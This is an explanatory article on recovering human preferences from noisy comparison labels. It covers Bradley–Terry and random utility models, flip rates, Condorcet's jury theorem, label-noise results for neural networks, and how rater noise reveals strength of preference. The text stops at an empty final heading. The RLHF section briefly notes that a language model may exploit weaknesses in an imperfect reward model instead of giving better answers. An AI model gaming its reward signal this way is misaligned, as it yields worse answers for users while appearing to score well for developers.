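# Can human preferences be recovered from noisy data?

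## What does it mean to recover preferences from noisy data?

Preference learning is the practice of working out what people want from their choices, comparisons and ratings, usually by fitting numerical scores to this data. Economists have long done this with the choices people make in markets and laboratories. AI developers now do it too, training chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. People make mistakes in these judgments, disagree with one another, and sometimes judge the same thing differently on different days. Researchers dispute whether they can recover the underlying preferences from such data, and if so under what conditions.

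In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 pairs of language model answers, each pair judged by four people. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the second explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Each rater marked which answer they preferred, or a tie, and whether the preferred answer was slightly or significantly better. The raters did not all choose the same answer for this prompt. Across MultiPref, they disagreed about the better answer on roughly 39% of pairs, even after Zhang and colleagues set aside the pairs on which nobody felt strongly.

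Suppose the raters split two against two on the necklaces. Why they split determines whether we can learn anything from the vote about which answer people prefer.

### Why raters split

The simplest explanation is a slip, as when a rater misreads an answer, gets tired, or clicks the wrong button. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who twice scored the same useless answer, which repeated the user's prompt word for word, and gave it 47 on a 100-point scale one time and 1 the other. They attribute the 47 to careless reading. Such slips are random error, or noise, which varies from one judgment to the next without favouring a particular wrong answer. The flip rate is the probability that a recorded judgment is the reverse of what the person truly prefers.

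Raters can also share a systematic error, or bias, which pushes their judgments in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur. Longer answers look more helpful than they are, and raters can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists both among the common sources of error in preference data. Suppose that on reflection the four raters would have favoured the short necklace answer three to one. A bias towards length could turn that into a tie. A stronger bias could make all four choose the long one, which would be the wrong answer, so agreement among raters is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

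Raters may also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Some people want the list of factors and others want a short reply. Such real differences between people's preferences are called heterogeneity, and Zhang and colleagues think they are the usual cause of disagreement. They read samples of split pairs by hand and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. In MultiPref, they attributed 38% of the splits at least partly to length, 20% to prompts that left the task unclear, and 14% to errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or minded less than others did. The readers agreed with each other only moderately on these causes (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A more basic problem is that a vote for the 356-word answer could come from a taste for detail or from a weakness for padding, and the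 recorded vote is the same either way.

Experts disagree in this way too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing for mental-health AI, traces disagreements among expert raters to the different professional frameworks and norms they judged by. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to ambiguous wording as another cause, since two raters with the same values may understand a question differently.

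The last explanation is that some raters had no settled preference and picked an answer because they had to. Ghafouri and colleagues report a rater who gave the same exchange (a user's "Hello" and the model's stock greeting) scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to say which score was the mistake. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes, and have documented them since the 1960s in people who answer political questions on which they have no opinion.

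All four explanations can produce the same two-against-two vote, but they call for different responses. If slips caused the split, more raters would settle it. If a bias toward longer answers caused it, adding raters with the same bias would not help. If tastes differ, someone has to decide whose taste counts, or give different people different answers. If no preference exists, averaging the votes will still produce a number, but there is no preference for it to estimate.

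### The terms

The preference to be recovered here is a person's ranking of options by how much they want them. A reward function, which economists call a utility function, gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The gap between two numbers can also represent how strongly the person prefers one option to the other, which a ranking doesn't show.

Not every set of preferences fits a reward function. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores for the three options can match all three judgments. The usual justification for using a single number is a 1940s theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives a utility function from a few axioms about consistent choice. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, argues that essentially none of these axioms hold for the people who label answers.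 In Lambert's account, their preferences drift and change with the framing of the question, and several separate concerns are combined into one score. That may overstate the problem for easy comparisons, but the existence of a reward function is still an assumption.

A comparison label records one judgment that option A is better than option B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The label shows that the rater preferred the second answer but not the reason, which may have been its accuracy, its caution or its extra length.

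Preference learning means fitting a reward function or a ranking to many such labels, or to choices and ratings. For language models, developers fit a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which output people would prefer. They commonly start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace its final layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the network until the answers raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones raters rejected.

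Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Developers first train the language model on examples of good answers written by people. Next they collect comparison labels and fit the reward model to them. Finally they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Liu and colleagues say the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the language model may exploit weaknesses in the scoring instead of giving better answers. In this last step the reward model judges answers in place of the human raters, so any error it learned from their labels becomes part of the training target.

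### Choice as value plus error

The usual way to connect noisy choices to a reward function is the random utility model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. At the moment of choice, each option has a felt value made up of its true reward and an error:

felt value of A = r(A) + e(A)

The person picks the option with the higher felt value. So they pick A over B when r(A) + e(A) is greater than r(B) + e(B), or equivalently, when e(B) − e(A) is smaller than r(A) − r(B). The probability of choosing A is the probability that this difference in errors is smaller than the difference in rewards. To calculate it, we have to specify how the errors are distributed.

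If the difference in errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one), the result is the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of being preferred to B. That chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Conversely, if A wins 75% of its comparisons with B, the reward difference is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable.

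The error term can stand for different things. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, mention noise in how a person perceives the options, passing changes in taste, and unobserved differences between people. What the fitted rewards describe depends on the source of the error. If it is one person's misperception, they describe that person's true preferences, but if it is variation across a crowd, they describe an average, which may match nobody in the crowd. A 75% win rate for A could come from one wavering rater or from a population in which three-quarters are certain of A and the rest are certain of B, and the formula returns 1.1 for both.

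Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading of the data for some judgments. When a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind at different times, they are willing to call that a weak preference for A. They object that the random utility model does not distinguish such raters from those who have no preference, or from those whose choices depend on something irrelevant, such as the wording of a prompt or the order of the answers.

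Comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards. If the long necklace answer has a reward of 1 and the short one 0, the model predicts the same pattern of votes as it would if the rewards were 101 and 100. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state as a basic limit that adding a constant to every reward has no observable effect. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either answer is good.

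The data also may not determine the scale of the rewards. The Bradley–Terry model sets the scale by assuming a fixed spread for the errors. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a more flexible model in which the errors are normally distributed and some answers attract noisier judgments than others. In that model, doubling every reward and every spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper resolves this by adding data on how likely each answer is to clear two fixed quality thresholds, which makes it possible to determine both the rewards and the spreads uniquely.

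### Unlimited data, enough data, good enough

People who ask whether noise defeats preference learning are often asking different questions without noticing. One is whether the reward function is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) separates what one could conclude from a sample of unlimited size from the weaker conclusions that a finite sample allows. Larger samples make the inferences researchers can already draw more precise, but to draw new kinds of inference, researchers need data on something else or further knowledge of the people they are studying.

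If a million raters judged the necklace example and 60% chose the long answer, we would know that share almost exactly. But it could mean that 60% of raters like detail, or that 40% do and some inattentive raters chose whatever looked more substantial. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate what raters want from how closely they attend and what they fall back on when they don't. For any candidate set of rewards, some fallback habits would reproduce the observed choices, so neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind helps. However, Manski points out that data that cannot identify a quantity exactly may still put bounds on it.

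Estimation concerns how many labels it takes to get close to the answer, assuming unlimited data would determine it. Four votes estimate the share of people who favour the long answer to within about 25 percentage points (one standard error), and 400 votes to within about 2.5. Pukdee and colleagues find that learning also depends on the margin between the options in each pair and on how well the comparisons connect the options to one another. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, each group gets its own ranking, and more labels of this kind will never place a poem above or below a recipe. A few comparisons between the groups make the full ranking identifiable, but estimating it accurately still takes many labels.

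Recovered preferences must also be adequate, meaning accurate enough to act on, and this depends on the use. A reward model that is right about most pairs may be good enough for choosing between two necklace answers but still be bad to train against, because training pushes the language model towards the answers with the highest scores, including those whose scores are mistakes. Lambert makes a related point when he calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Developers fit the reward model to predict labels and then test it on predicting more labels, but they care about the behaviour of the language model they train with it.

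Success on one of these questions does not guarantee success on the next. Suppose a reward model is fitted to a million labels from raters who favour length. It would predict further labels from those raters very well, so it would succeed as estimation, but it would also score padded answers too highly. Testing it on more labels from the same raters would not reveal this fault, because those labels share it.

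### The two positions

Both sides of the dispute agree that large samples cancel out random errors but not shared ones. They disagree about how much of the error in real judgments is random and how much is shared, and whether anyone can tell the two apart.

On one view, noise makes learning preferences slower and more expensive, but not impossible. With enough judgments, random errors cancel out, and a better model of the errors can account for systematic ones. Much of applied economics takes this view, using random utility models to estimate what people want from inconsistent choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues share it, but stress that choices alone reveal no preference without assumptions about the noise. They propose using response times to supply the missing information, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better to them. Standard RLHF practice relies on a rougher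 version of the view, that pipelines already work and inconsistencies average out at scale. Ghafouri and colleagues reject this as a general defence, but grant that it holds when raters understand the task alike, have stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

The opposing view includes several objections that differ in how much they would rule out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, holds that raters' errors are not random, so a system that learned their feedback perfectly would learn a false description of what they want. This objection still leaves room to correct for known biases. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann go further and argue that behaviour alone cannot show which part of it is preference and which is error. If so, any correction has to come from assumptions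 or other evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues raise the possibility that, for some of the most important value-laden questions, people had no preference until they were asked, a problem that no correction would solve.

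## Why do random errors cancel when many judgments are combined?

Suppose many people compare answers A and B, and a share q of them would choose A if nobody made mistakes. Each person's label then flips with probability e, whichever answer that person prefers. A recorded vote for A can come about in two ways. Someone who prefers A may record it correctly, which accounts for a share q(1 − e) of the labels, or someone who prefers B may slip, which accounts for (1 − q)e. Adding the two gives

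observed share for A = e + (1 − 2e)q

Take the necklace raters who on reflection favour the short answer three to one, so that q is 0.75. At a flip rate of 30%, the short answer gets 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 60% of the votes. It still wins, but by 60 to 40 instead of 75 to 25. Subtracting one half from each side of the formula shows that this holds generally:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(q − ½)

As long as e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the observed share falls on the same side of one half as q, and noise shrinks the majority without reversing it. If e is exactly one half, every pair splits evenly regardless of what people prefer, so the labels carry no information. If e is above one half, the majority reverses.

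The size of the majority is harder to recover than its direction. An observed share of 60% could come from a 75% majority with a 30% flip rate, from complete agreement with a 40% flip rate, or from a 60% majority with no errors at all. Anyone who knows the flip rate e can solve the formula for q. Without e, a large enough vote still shows which answer most people prefer, but not how large the majority is.

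### What the noise costs

In a sample of n labels, the observed share typically differs from its expected value by about 1/(2√n) when the vote is close. We can reliably tell which side of one half the true share q lies on only if this chance variation is small compared with the margin, (1 − 2e)(q − ½), where e is the error rate. Errors shrink the margin by a factor of 1 − 2e. Since chance variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

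Suppose everyone truly prefers A and the flip rate is 30%, so each label is right 70% of the time. With 25 labels, the majority is right if at least 13 of them are, which has a probability of about 98% under the binomial distribution. At a flip rate of 45%, each label is right 55% of the time. The expected margin over one half falls to a quarter, from 20 percentage points to 5, so by the rule, 16 times as many labels, or 400, should give the same reliability. The exact number is about 440, because individual labels also vary slightly more as the flip rate nears one half. Five labels are enough for 99% reliability at a flip rate of 10%, but reaching 98% at a flip rate of 49% takes about 11,000.

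A better way of processing the labels would not, in general, remove the need for more of them. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves that, whatever the learning method, a classifier trained on n noisy labels will in the worst case fall short of the best possible one by at least on the order of (1/κ)√(1/n), where κ is the margin in the noisy labels divided by the margin in error-free ones. When flips are equally likely in both directions, κ is 1 − 2e, so the number of labels needed again grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². The paper also proves that a learner can come close to this limit by ignoring the noise and fitting the labels as though they were all correct.

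### Condorcet's jury theorem

The result for repeated votes dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, with the probability approaching certainty. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so a single voter does better than any larger group. In preference learning, p corresponds to 1 − e.

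The theorem assumes that there is a right answer, so it covers mistakes but not raters who have no preference or whose tastes differ. It also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that once the right answer is fixed, knowing that one voter got it wrong gives no clue about whether another did. If 25 raters all rely on one misleading summary of the answers, they provide one piece of evidence rather than 25, and the majority is no more reliable than that summary. Partial dependence also limits accuracy. If there is a 10% chance that an ambiguous prompt misleads everybody at once, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many people vote. Asking the same rater again may not help either, since someone who misunderstood a question once will probably misunderstand it the same way again.

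### Learning from one label per pair

MultiPref has four labels per pair, far short of 25. With a flip rate of 30%, deciding each pair by its own majority would leave many of them wrong. Reward models instead learn features that many answers have in common, such as accuracy or length, and use the same estimate of how much each feature matters across all the pairs.

Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its accuracy, length and caution, and a developer collects 10,000 pairs of answers on different topics, with one label per pair. Every pair whose answers differ in accuracy provides evidence about the weight on accuracy. A rater's mistake on one question may push the estimate of that weight up, and a mistake on another may push it down. Because 10,000 labels go into estimating only three weights, these random errors largely cancel. The developer can then use the fitted rewards to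 correct individual labels. For example, a label is probably a mistake if it favours a much less accurate answer that has no advantage in length or caution.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a version of this for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparison labels without fitting a separate reward model. They assumed that labels flip at random at a known rate, and that the model's scores are a weighted sum of d features, such as the outputs of its last internal layer. The trained model then falls short of the best achievable reward by an amount on the order of

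(1/(1 − 2e)) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of labelled pairs. The data needed therefore depends on how many weights there are to learn, and nothing in the formula requires several labels on the same pair. Holding the shortfall fixed, a 30% flip rate calls for about six times as many pairs as error-free labels would. The proof applies to a training loss that corrects for the flips, and it requires the data to cover the features well. If both answers in every pair had the same length, no number of labels would reveal how much people care about length.

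Even without features, fitting a single ranking to all the comparisons combines evidence across pairs. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied the case where each pair of items is compared only once, as in a football league where every two teams play one match. Each result is right with probability at least ½ + γ, and the errors are independent. They proved that the ranking that conflicts with the fewest results is very likely to be close to the true one. As the number of items grows, the average distance between an item's estimated and true positions stays bounded, and the largest distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The ranking will generally not be exactly right, because the only direct evidence about the order of two neighbours in the true ranking is a single noisy comparison.

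A badly wrong ranking is unlikely to fit the data as well as the true one because the two disagree about many pairs, and at least half of the results on those pairs would have to be wrong. If the rankings disagree on d pairs, Braverman and Mossel bound the probability of this at exp(−2dγ²), where γ is ½ − e and e is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 30%, a ranking that swaps two neighbours fits better than the true one 30% of the time. A ranking that differs on 200 pairs has less than one chance in eight million of fitting at least as well. There are many more badly wrong rankings than slightly wrong ones, so Braverman and Mossel also had to show that the chance of any badly wrong ranking fitting at least as well stays small.

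A developer who can repeat comparisons could collect labels for each pair until the majority is reliable. The 2023 paper *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* describes this approach. To sort n items, it repeats each comparison in a standard sorting method on the order of log n times, for a total on the order of n(log n)² comparisons. Braverman and Mossel cite methods that recover the order with only about n log n comparisons, so making every pair reliable on its own uses more labels than the ranking needs.

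### Raters who lean towards the first answer

So far, both kinds of mistake have had the same probability. Suppose instead that raters lean towards whichever answer they read first, so that they record the wrong answer 10% of the time when they prefer the first and 40% of the time when they prefer the second. If A always comes first and a share q of raters prefer it, its observed share is 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q. This exceeds one half when q is above 20%. An answer that only a quarter of raters prefer would therefore win with 52.5% of the votes, even though each rater is more likely than not to record their true preference. Collecting more labels in the same order would only make the wrong result look more certain.

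Showing each pair in both orders, to equal numbers of raters, solves this. When A comes second, its share is 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.5q. The average over both orders is

observed share for A = 0.25 + 0.5q

This is the original formula with a flip rate of 25%, the average of the two error rates. The leaning has become symmetric noise, which means more labels are needed but doesn't change which answer the majority prefers. The same algebra works for any two error rates that add to less than one. A rater who mislabels the second answer 60% of the time can still contribute useful data if they mislabel the first less than 40% of the time. If each pair gets only one label, a developer can randomise the order of the answers so that the leaning cancels across pairs.

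Randomising the order of two answers can cancel a bias towards the first one because the developer controls the order, and the order has nothing to do with the answers themselves. It can't cancel a bias towards long answers, because the longer answer is longer in either position. The bias towards the first answer also has to be equally strong whichever answer comes first. If raters favoured the first answer more when it was the longer of the two, swapping the order would leave part of the bias in place.

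Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, cite a 1992 result by Gábor Lugosi that measures the damage from uneven flip rates a and b, both below one half. Even the best predictor makes some errors when people disagree, because it fails for whoever is in the minority. With unlimited data, a learner that does not know the two rates can end up with that minimum error multiplied by as much as

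1 + 2|a − b| / (1 − 2 max(a, b))

For rates of 10% and 40%, the multiplier is 4. For equal rates it is 1, so the penalty disappears.

### Flip rates that vary between comparisons

Some comparisons are harder than others, so a single flip rate for a whole dataset is unrealistic. Zhu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, a learner flexible enough to fit the pattern in the noisy labels will still get every comparison right if each one has a definite right answer and the right label is always more likely than the wrong one. The flip rate can be 5% on an easy pair and 45% on a hard one, and the learner doesn't need to know either rate.

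Majority voting can fail even when the average flip rate is below one half. Suppose the rate is 10% on nine-tenths of comparisons and 60% on the rest. The average is 15%, but the majority tends to be wrong on one comparison in ten, and collecting more labels makes it more likely to be wrong there. In the worst case, no method that uses only the labels can do better than guessing on these comparisons, because the labels don't show which comparisons they are.

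Zhu and colleagues prove that if people truly disagree about a comparison, the flips on it must also be equally likely in both directions, though the rate may vary from one comparison to another. Otherwise, the combined vote can pick the less popular answer even when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, as in the example of the raters who lean towards the first answer.

### How much noise neural networks have withstood

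These proofs mostly concern idealised learners. In 2017 it was less clear how wrong labels would affect a neural network, which can fit an individual wrong label as easily as a right one. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested this with images in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They kept one correct label for every training image and added copies of the image with random labels. On their main dataset, a standard collection of handwritten digits called MNIST, they added up to 100 of these copies for each correct label.

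A random label has a one in ten chance of being correct, so at the highest noise level, with 100 random labels added for each correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A network with four convolutional layers (a design suited to images) still identified 91% of the digits in an error-free test set. A perceptron, the simplest network tested, identified about 40%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best network was still more than 85% accurate with ten random labels per correct one.

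The networks succeeded because the right digit was still the most common label for each image, by about one percentage point. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each based on the average over a batch of images. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that within a batch, the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel, while those from the slightly more frequent correct labels add up. Larger batches made the networks more robust, which is consistent with this explanation.

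Preference learning would not work with 89% wrong labels, even though digit classification can. With ten digits, the errors are spread over nine wrong answers, none of which gets many votes, whereas a comparison has only one wrong answer, which receives all the errors. Adding 100 coin-flip labels to each correct comparison label would produce a flip rate of 49.5%, and by the square rule the learner would need about 10,000 times as many labels as it would without errors.

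Random errors are also the easiest kind to overcome, so Rolnick and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the errors favoured particular wrong digits. They used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and gradually made one wrong digit more common. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that digit became nearly as common as the right one, then collapsed. The results were similar whether or not the favoured digit was one that networks easily confuse with the right one. The errors could depend on which digit the image showed but not on the particular image, so the experiment did not test errors like those of a rater who misreads only sloppy handwriting.

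The network needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The total, including random labels, rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or about 23-fold. This is close to the square rule's prediction of about 21-fold, given that the thresholds are approximate. The prediction follows from the right digit's lead over each wrong one, which fell from 1/11 to 1/51. With the same total number of labels, correct ones always gave better results than noisy ones.

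Priebe and colleagues later proved the case of uniform errors, where every wrong label is equally likely. With K possible labels, a suitable network trained on the noisy labels approaches the best possible accuracy as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. The limit is 90% wrong labels with ten categories and 50% with two. Uniform noise pulls the probabilities of all the labels closer together but keeps their order, so the most likely label stays the most likely. For K = 2, this is the flip-rate formula again.

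The theorem applies as the amount of data grows without bound, and it requires a network that converges on the true frequencies of the noisy labels. Researchers have proved such convergence only for certain designs and training procedures. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce this requirement in their experiments, but their networks still tolerated noise almost up to the predicted limit. When they allowed each digit to be mislabeled only as the next digit, the limit dropped to 50%, because the errors were no longer spread over nine alternatives.

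Errors that depend on the item do much more damage than random ones. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) gave 20% of the MNIST images wrong labels. Accuracy stayed near 100% when the wrong labels were scattered at random, but fell to about 80% when they were concentrated in groups of similar images. They found that a network's prediction tends to match the most common label among similar training images, much as if those images had held a vote. Wrong labels rarely win that vote when they are scattered, but they do win in groups where they are concentrated. Their example of concentrated errors is a person labelling pictures of cats and dogs who marks every poodle as a cat.

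Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, reached a similar conclusion with artificial data. Networks withstood uniform noise up to the (K − 1)/K limit, but the worst item-dependent errors reduced accuracy substantially when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The most harmful errors were on items whose true label was clearest, because they created a false boundary far from the real one. This is mildly reassuring for preference learning if raters err mostly on close calls, but less so if some feature, such as length, leads them to reject clearly better answers.

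When data is limited, a large network may also memorise individual wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues trained an entire image network on noisy labels, and its accuracy fell as the noise increased. A simple classifier did much better when it used features that another network had learned without any of the noisy labels. It reached 95.7% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled 40% of the images. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong label was more likely than the right one for at most about 4% of those images, so most of the human errors in this dataset behaved like noise that a majority vote can overcome. A reward model also starts from features learned without preference labels, but developers often then adjust the whole network, which could bring back some of the risk of memorising errors.

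In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse what happens when training on noisy preference labels stops after a limited number of steps, as it does in practice. They find that performance on new comparisons declines as the noise rate rises, and the decline depends on the type of noise, the number of labels and how the preference data is distributed.

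## What can the errors themselves reveal about strength of preference?

Most calculations so far used the same flip rate for every comparison. If raters make more mistakes when two answers are close, their mistakes carry information about the size of the gap that a perfect rater's labels would not. A rater who never errs and prefers A to B chooses A every time, whether A is slightly better or far better, so we learn no more from a thousand of their labels than from one. But if the rater sometimes confuses similar answers, they might choose A 60% of the time when the gap is small and 99% of the time when it is large.

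Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove for a very simple case that errors can reveal how strong a preference is. One option is worth an unknown positive whole number and the other is worth 0. A perfectly rational person always takes the first, so their choices reveal nothing about the number. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model takes it more often the larger the number is, so anyone who knew exactly how often they take it could work out the number.

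An error-free rater comparing three answers would give the same labels whether the rewards were 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that this kind of ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. For example, someone who just has to pick the best of the three answers needs only their order.

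Knowing the order of someone's preferences is not enough to choose between options with uncertain results. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends conferences to a student. It learns which types of paper are most relevant by asking professors. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an average value of 6.6. Another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the order of the three types would be the same, but the second conference would have the higher average, 5.2 compared with 5.0.

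### From choice shares to distances

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of choices that go to A. A 73% share means a difference of about 1, and a 95% share means about 2.9. The differences add up along the scale. If A wins 73% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 73% of its comparisons with C, then A is about 2 above C and should beat it 88% of the time.

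Lopsided shares are hard to convert accurately. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the estimated difference by 0.04, but moving from 95% to 96% changes it by 0.23. At 100% the formula gives infinity, but the actual difference could be any size, as with the error-free rater.

The rater's noise sets the units. To show this, we can add a noise scale b to the model, where a higher b means fewer errors:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r(A) − r(B))))

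A 73% share now implies only that b times the difference is about 1. Fixing b at 1, as the ordinary formula does, is fine for comparing one rater's preferences with each other, for instance to say that they prefer A to B three times as strongly as C to D. It doesn't work for comparing different raters, because if one chooses A 95% of the time and another chooses it 73% of the time, the first may care more about the difference or may just be more careful.

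Freedman and colleagues show that the same limit applies to estimating a rater's b, since choice shares determine b only up to a factor that depends on the unknown reward gap. If all raters have the same underlying rewards, asking them about the same pair puts their noise levels on a common scale.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that in training data for language models, raters usually compare the same two answers only once, so there is no share to convert. A reward model has to estimate the share from similar pairs. Suppose 100 pairs have about the same gap in accuracy, and the answers are otherwise alike. If raters prefer the more accurate answer in 73 of them, the model can infer that this gap is worth about 1.

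### Too few errors and too many

Suppose A is better than B by exactly 1, and we know b but not the difference. The share choosing A moves by b × p(1 − p) for each unit of change in the difference, and a single label has a variance of p(1 − p). The information in one label about the difference (its Fisher information, in statistical terms) is the square of that slope divided by the variance:

information per label = b²p(1 − p)

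The number of labels needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to this. The table gives the number needed to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1.

| Noise scale b | Share of labels that are wrong | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 0.44 | 230 |
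| 5 | 0.7% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

The best rater for estimating the strength of a preference has b near 2.4 and is wrong about 8% of the time. A much noisier rater is close to flipping a coin whatever the difference. A much more reliable one chooses A almost every time, and would also do so if the difference were 2 or 3. The last row is only a rough approximation, because 22,000 labels from that rater would contain about one mistake, and the whole estimate would depend on it. That rater is still the best of the six for learning which answer is better, and one label would nearly always be enough.

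The ideal b depends on the pair. Information peaks when b times the difference is about 2.4, so the ideal b is 0.6 for a difference of 4 and 4.8 for a difference of 0.5. In both cases, the ideal rater is wrong about 8% of the time on that pair.

Developers usually can't change how noisy their raters are, but they can choose which pairs to show them. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the same measure to choose pairs, with the difference between the two answers' features in place of b. A pair is informative if its answers differ a lot in their features but the result is still in doubt. The paper compares a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. An evenly split pair isn't necessarily the best choice, since two nearly identical answers also split the vote, and the model learns little from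 them about which features matter. The paper compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using two datasets and three language models, and found that methods built on this measure performed strongly and consistently.

### Asking less reliable teachers

If errors reveal distances, a learner may do better by asking someone who makes more errors. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, using a simulation of restaurant recommendations. A restaurant's reward was a weighted sum of its cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it was vegan-friendly. The learner had to discover the three weights by asking simulated teachers which of two restaurants they preferred. The 21 teachers shared the same weights but had values of b evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The learner knew each teacher's b, and before each of its 100 questions it worked out which teacher's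 answer was expected to improve its estimate most.

Over 100 runs with different true weights, this method learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most reliable teacher, picking teachers at random, or always asking a teacher with b = 1. The learner began with reliable teachers, whose answers quickly showed which restaurant in a pair was better, and moved to less reliable ones once it needed to know how much better it was.

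Barnett and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited random questions, the learner's estimate converges on the true weights as long as every teacher's b is above zero and finite. A teacher with b at zero answers at random, and one with infinite b reveals only which option in each pair has the higher reward. The simulation favored noisy teachers, however. The weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so many pairs of restaurants had large reward gaps, on which a teacher with b at 4 would almost never err. The reliable teachers would have been more informative if the gaps had been smaller.

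The conference example shows how a teacher can be too noisy. One professor has a b of 50 and is practically never wrong, while another has a b of 0.01. Freedman and colleagues note that the noisy professor is sometimes more informative to ask, because how often they make mistakes depends on the size of the gap. But that professor would prefer application to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if the gap were 3 and 50.25% if it were 1. Even with 10,000 answers, the standard error would be as large as the difference between those percentages. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, a learner that chose which professor to ask recovered the relevance scores more accurately than one assigned a professor at random. Some of that gain could have come from avoiding a third professor, whose answers were completely random.

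Systematic errors can also be informative if the observer knows what they are. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrational behaviour, including short-sightedness and undue optimism, in small artificial environments. For seven of the eight, an observer with the right model could learn more about the person's rewards from some degree of irrationality than from perfectly rational behaviour. In one driving simulation, a car merges into traffic, and the observer has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if the weight on speed is high enough, which removes about half of the observer's uncertainty.

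### Firm decisions about uncertain facts

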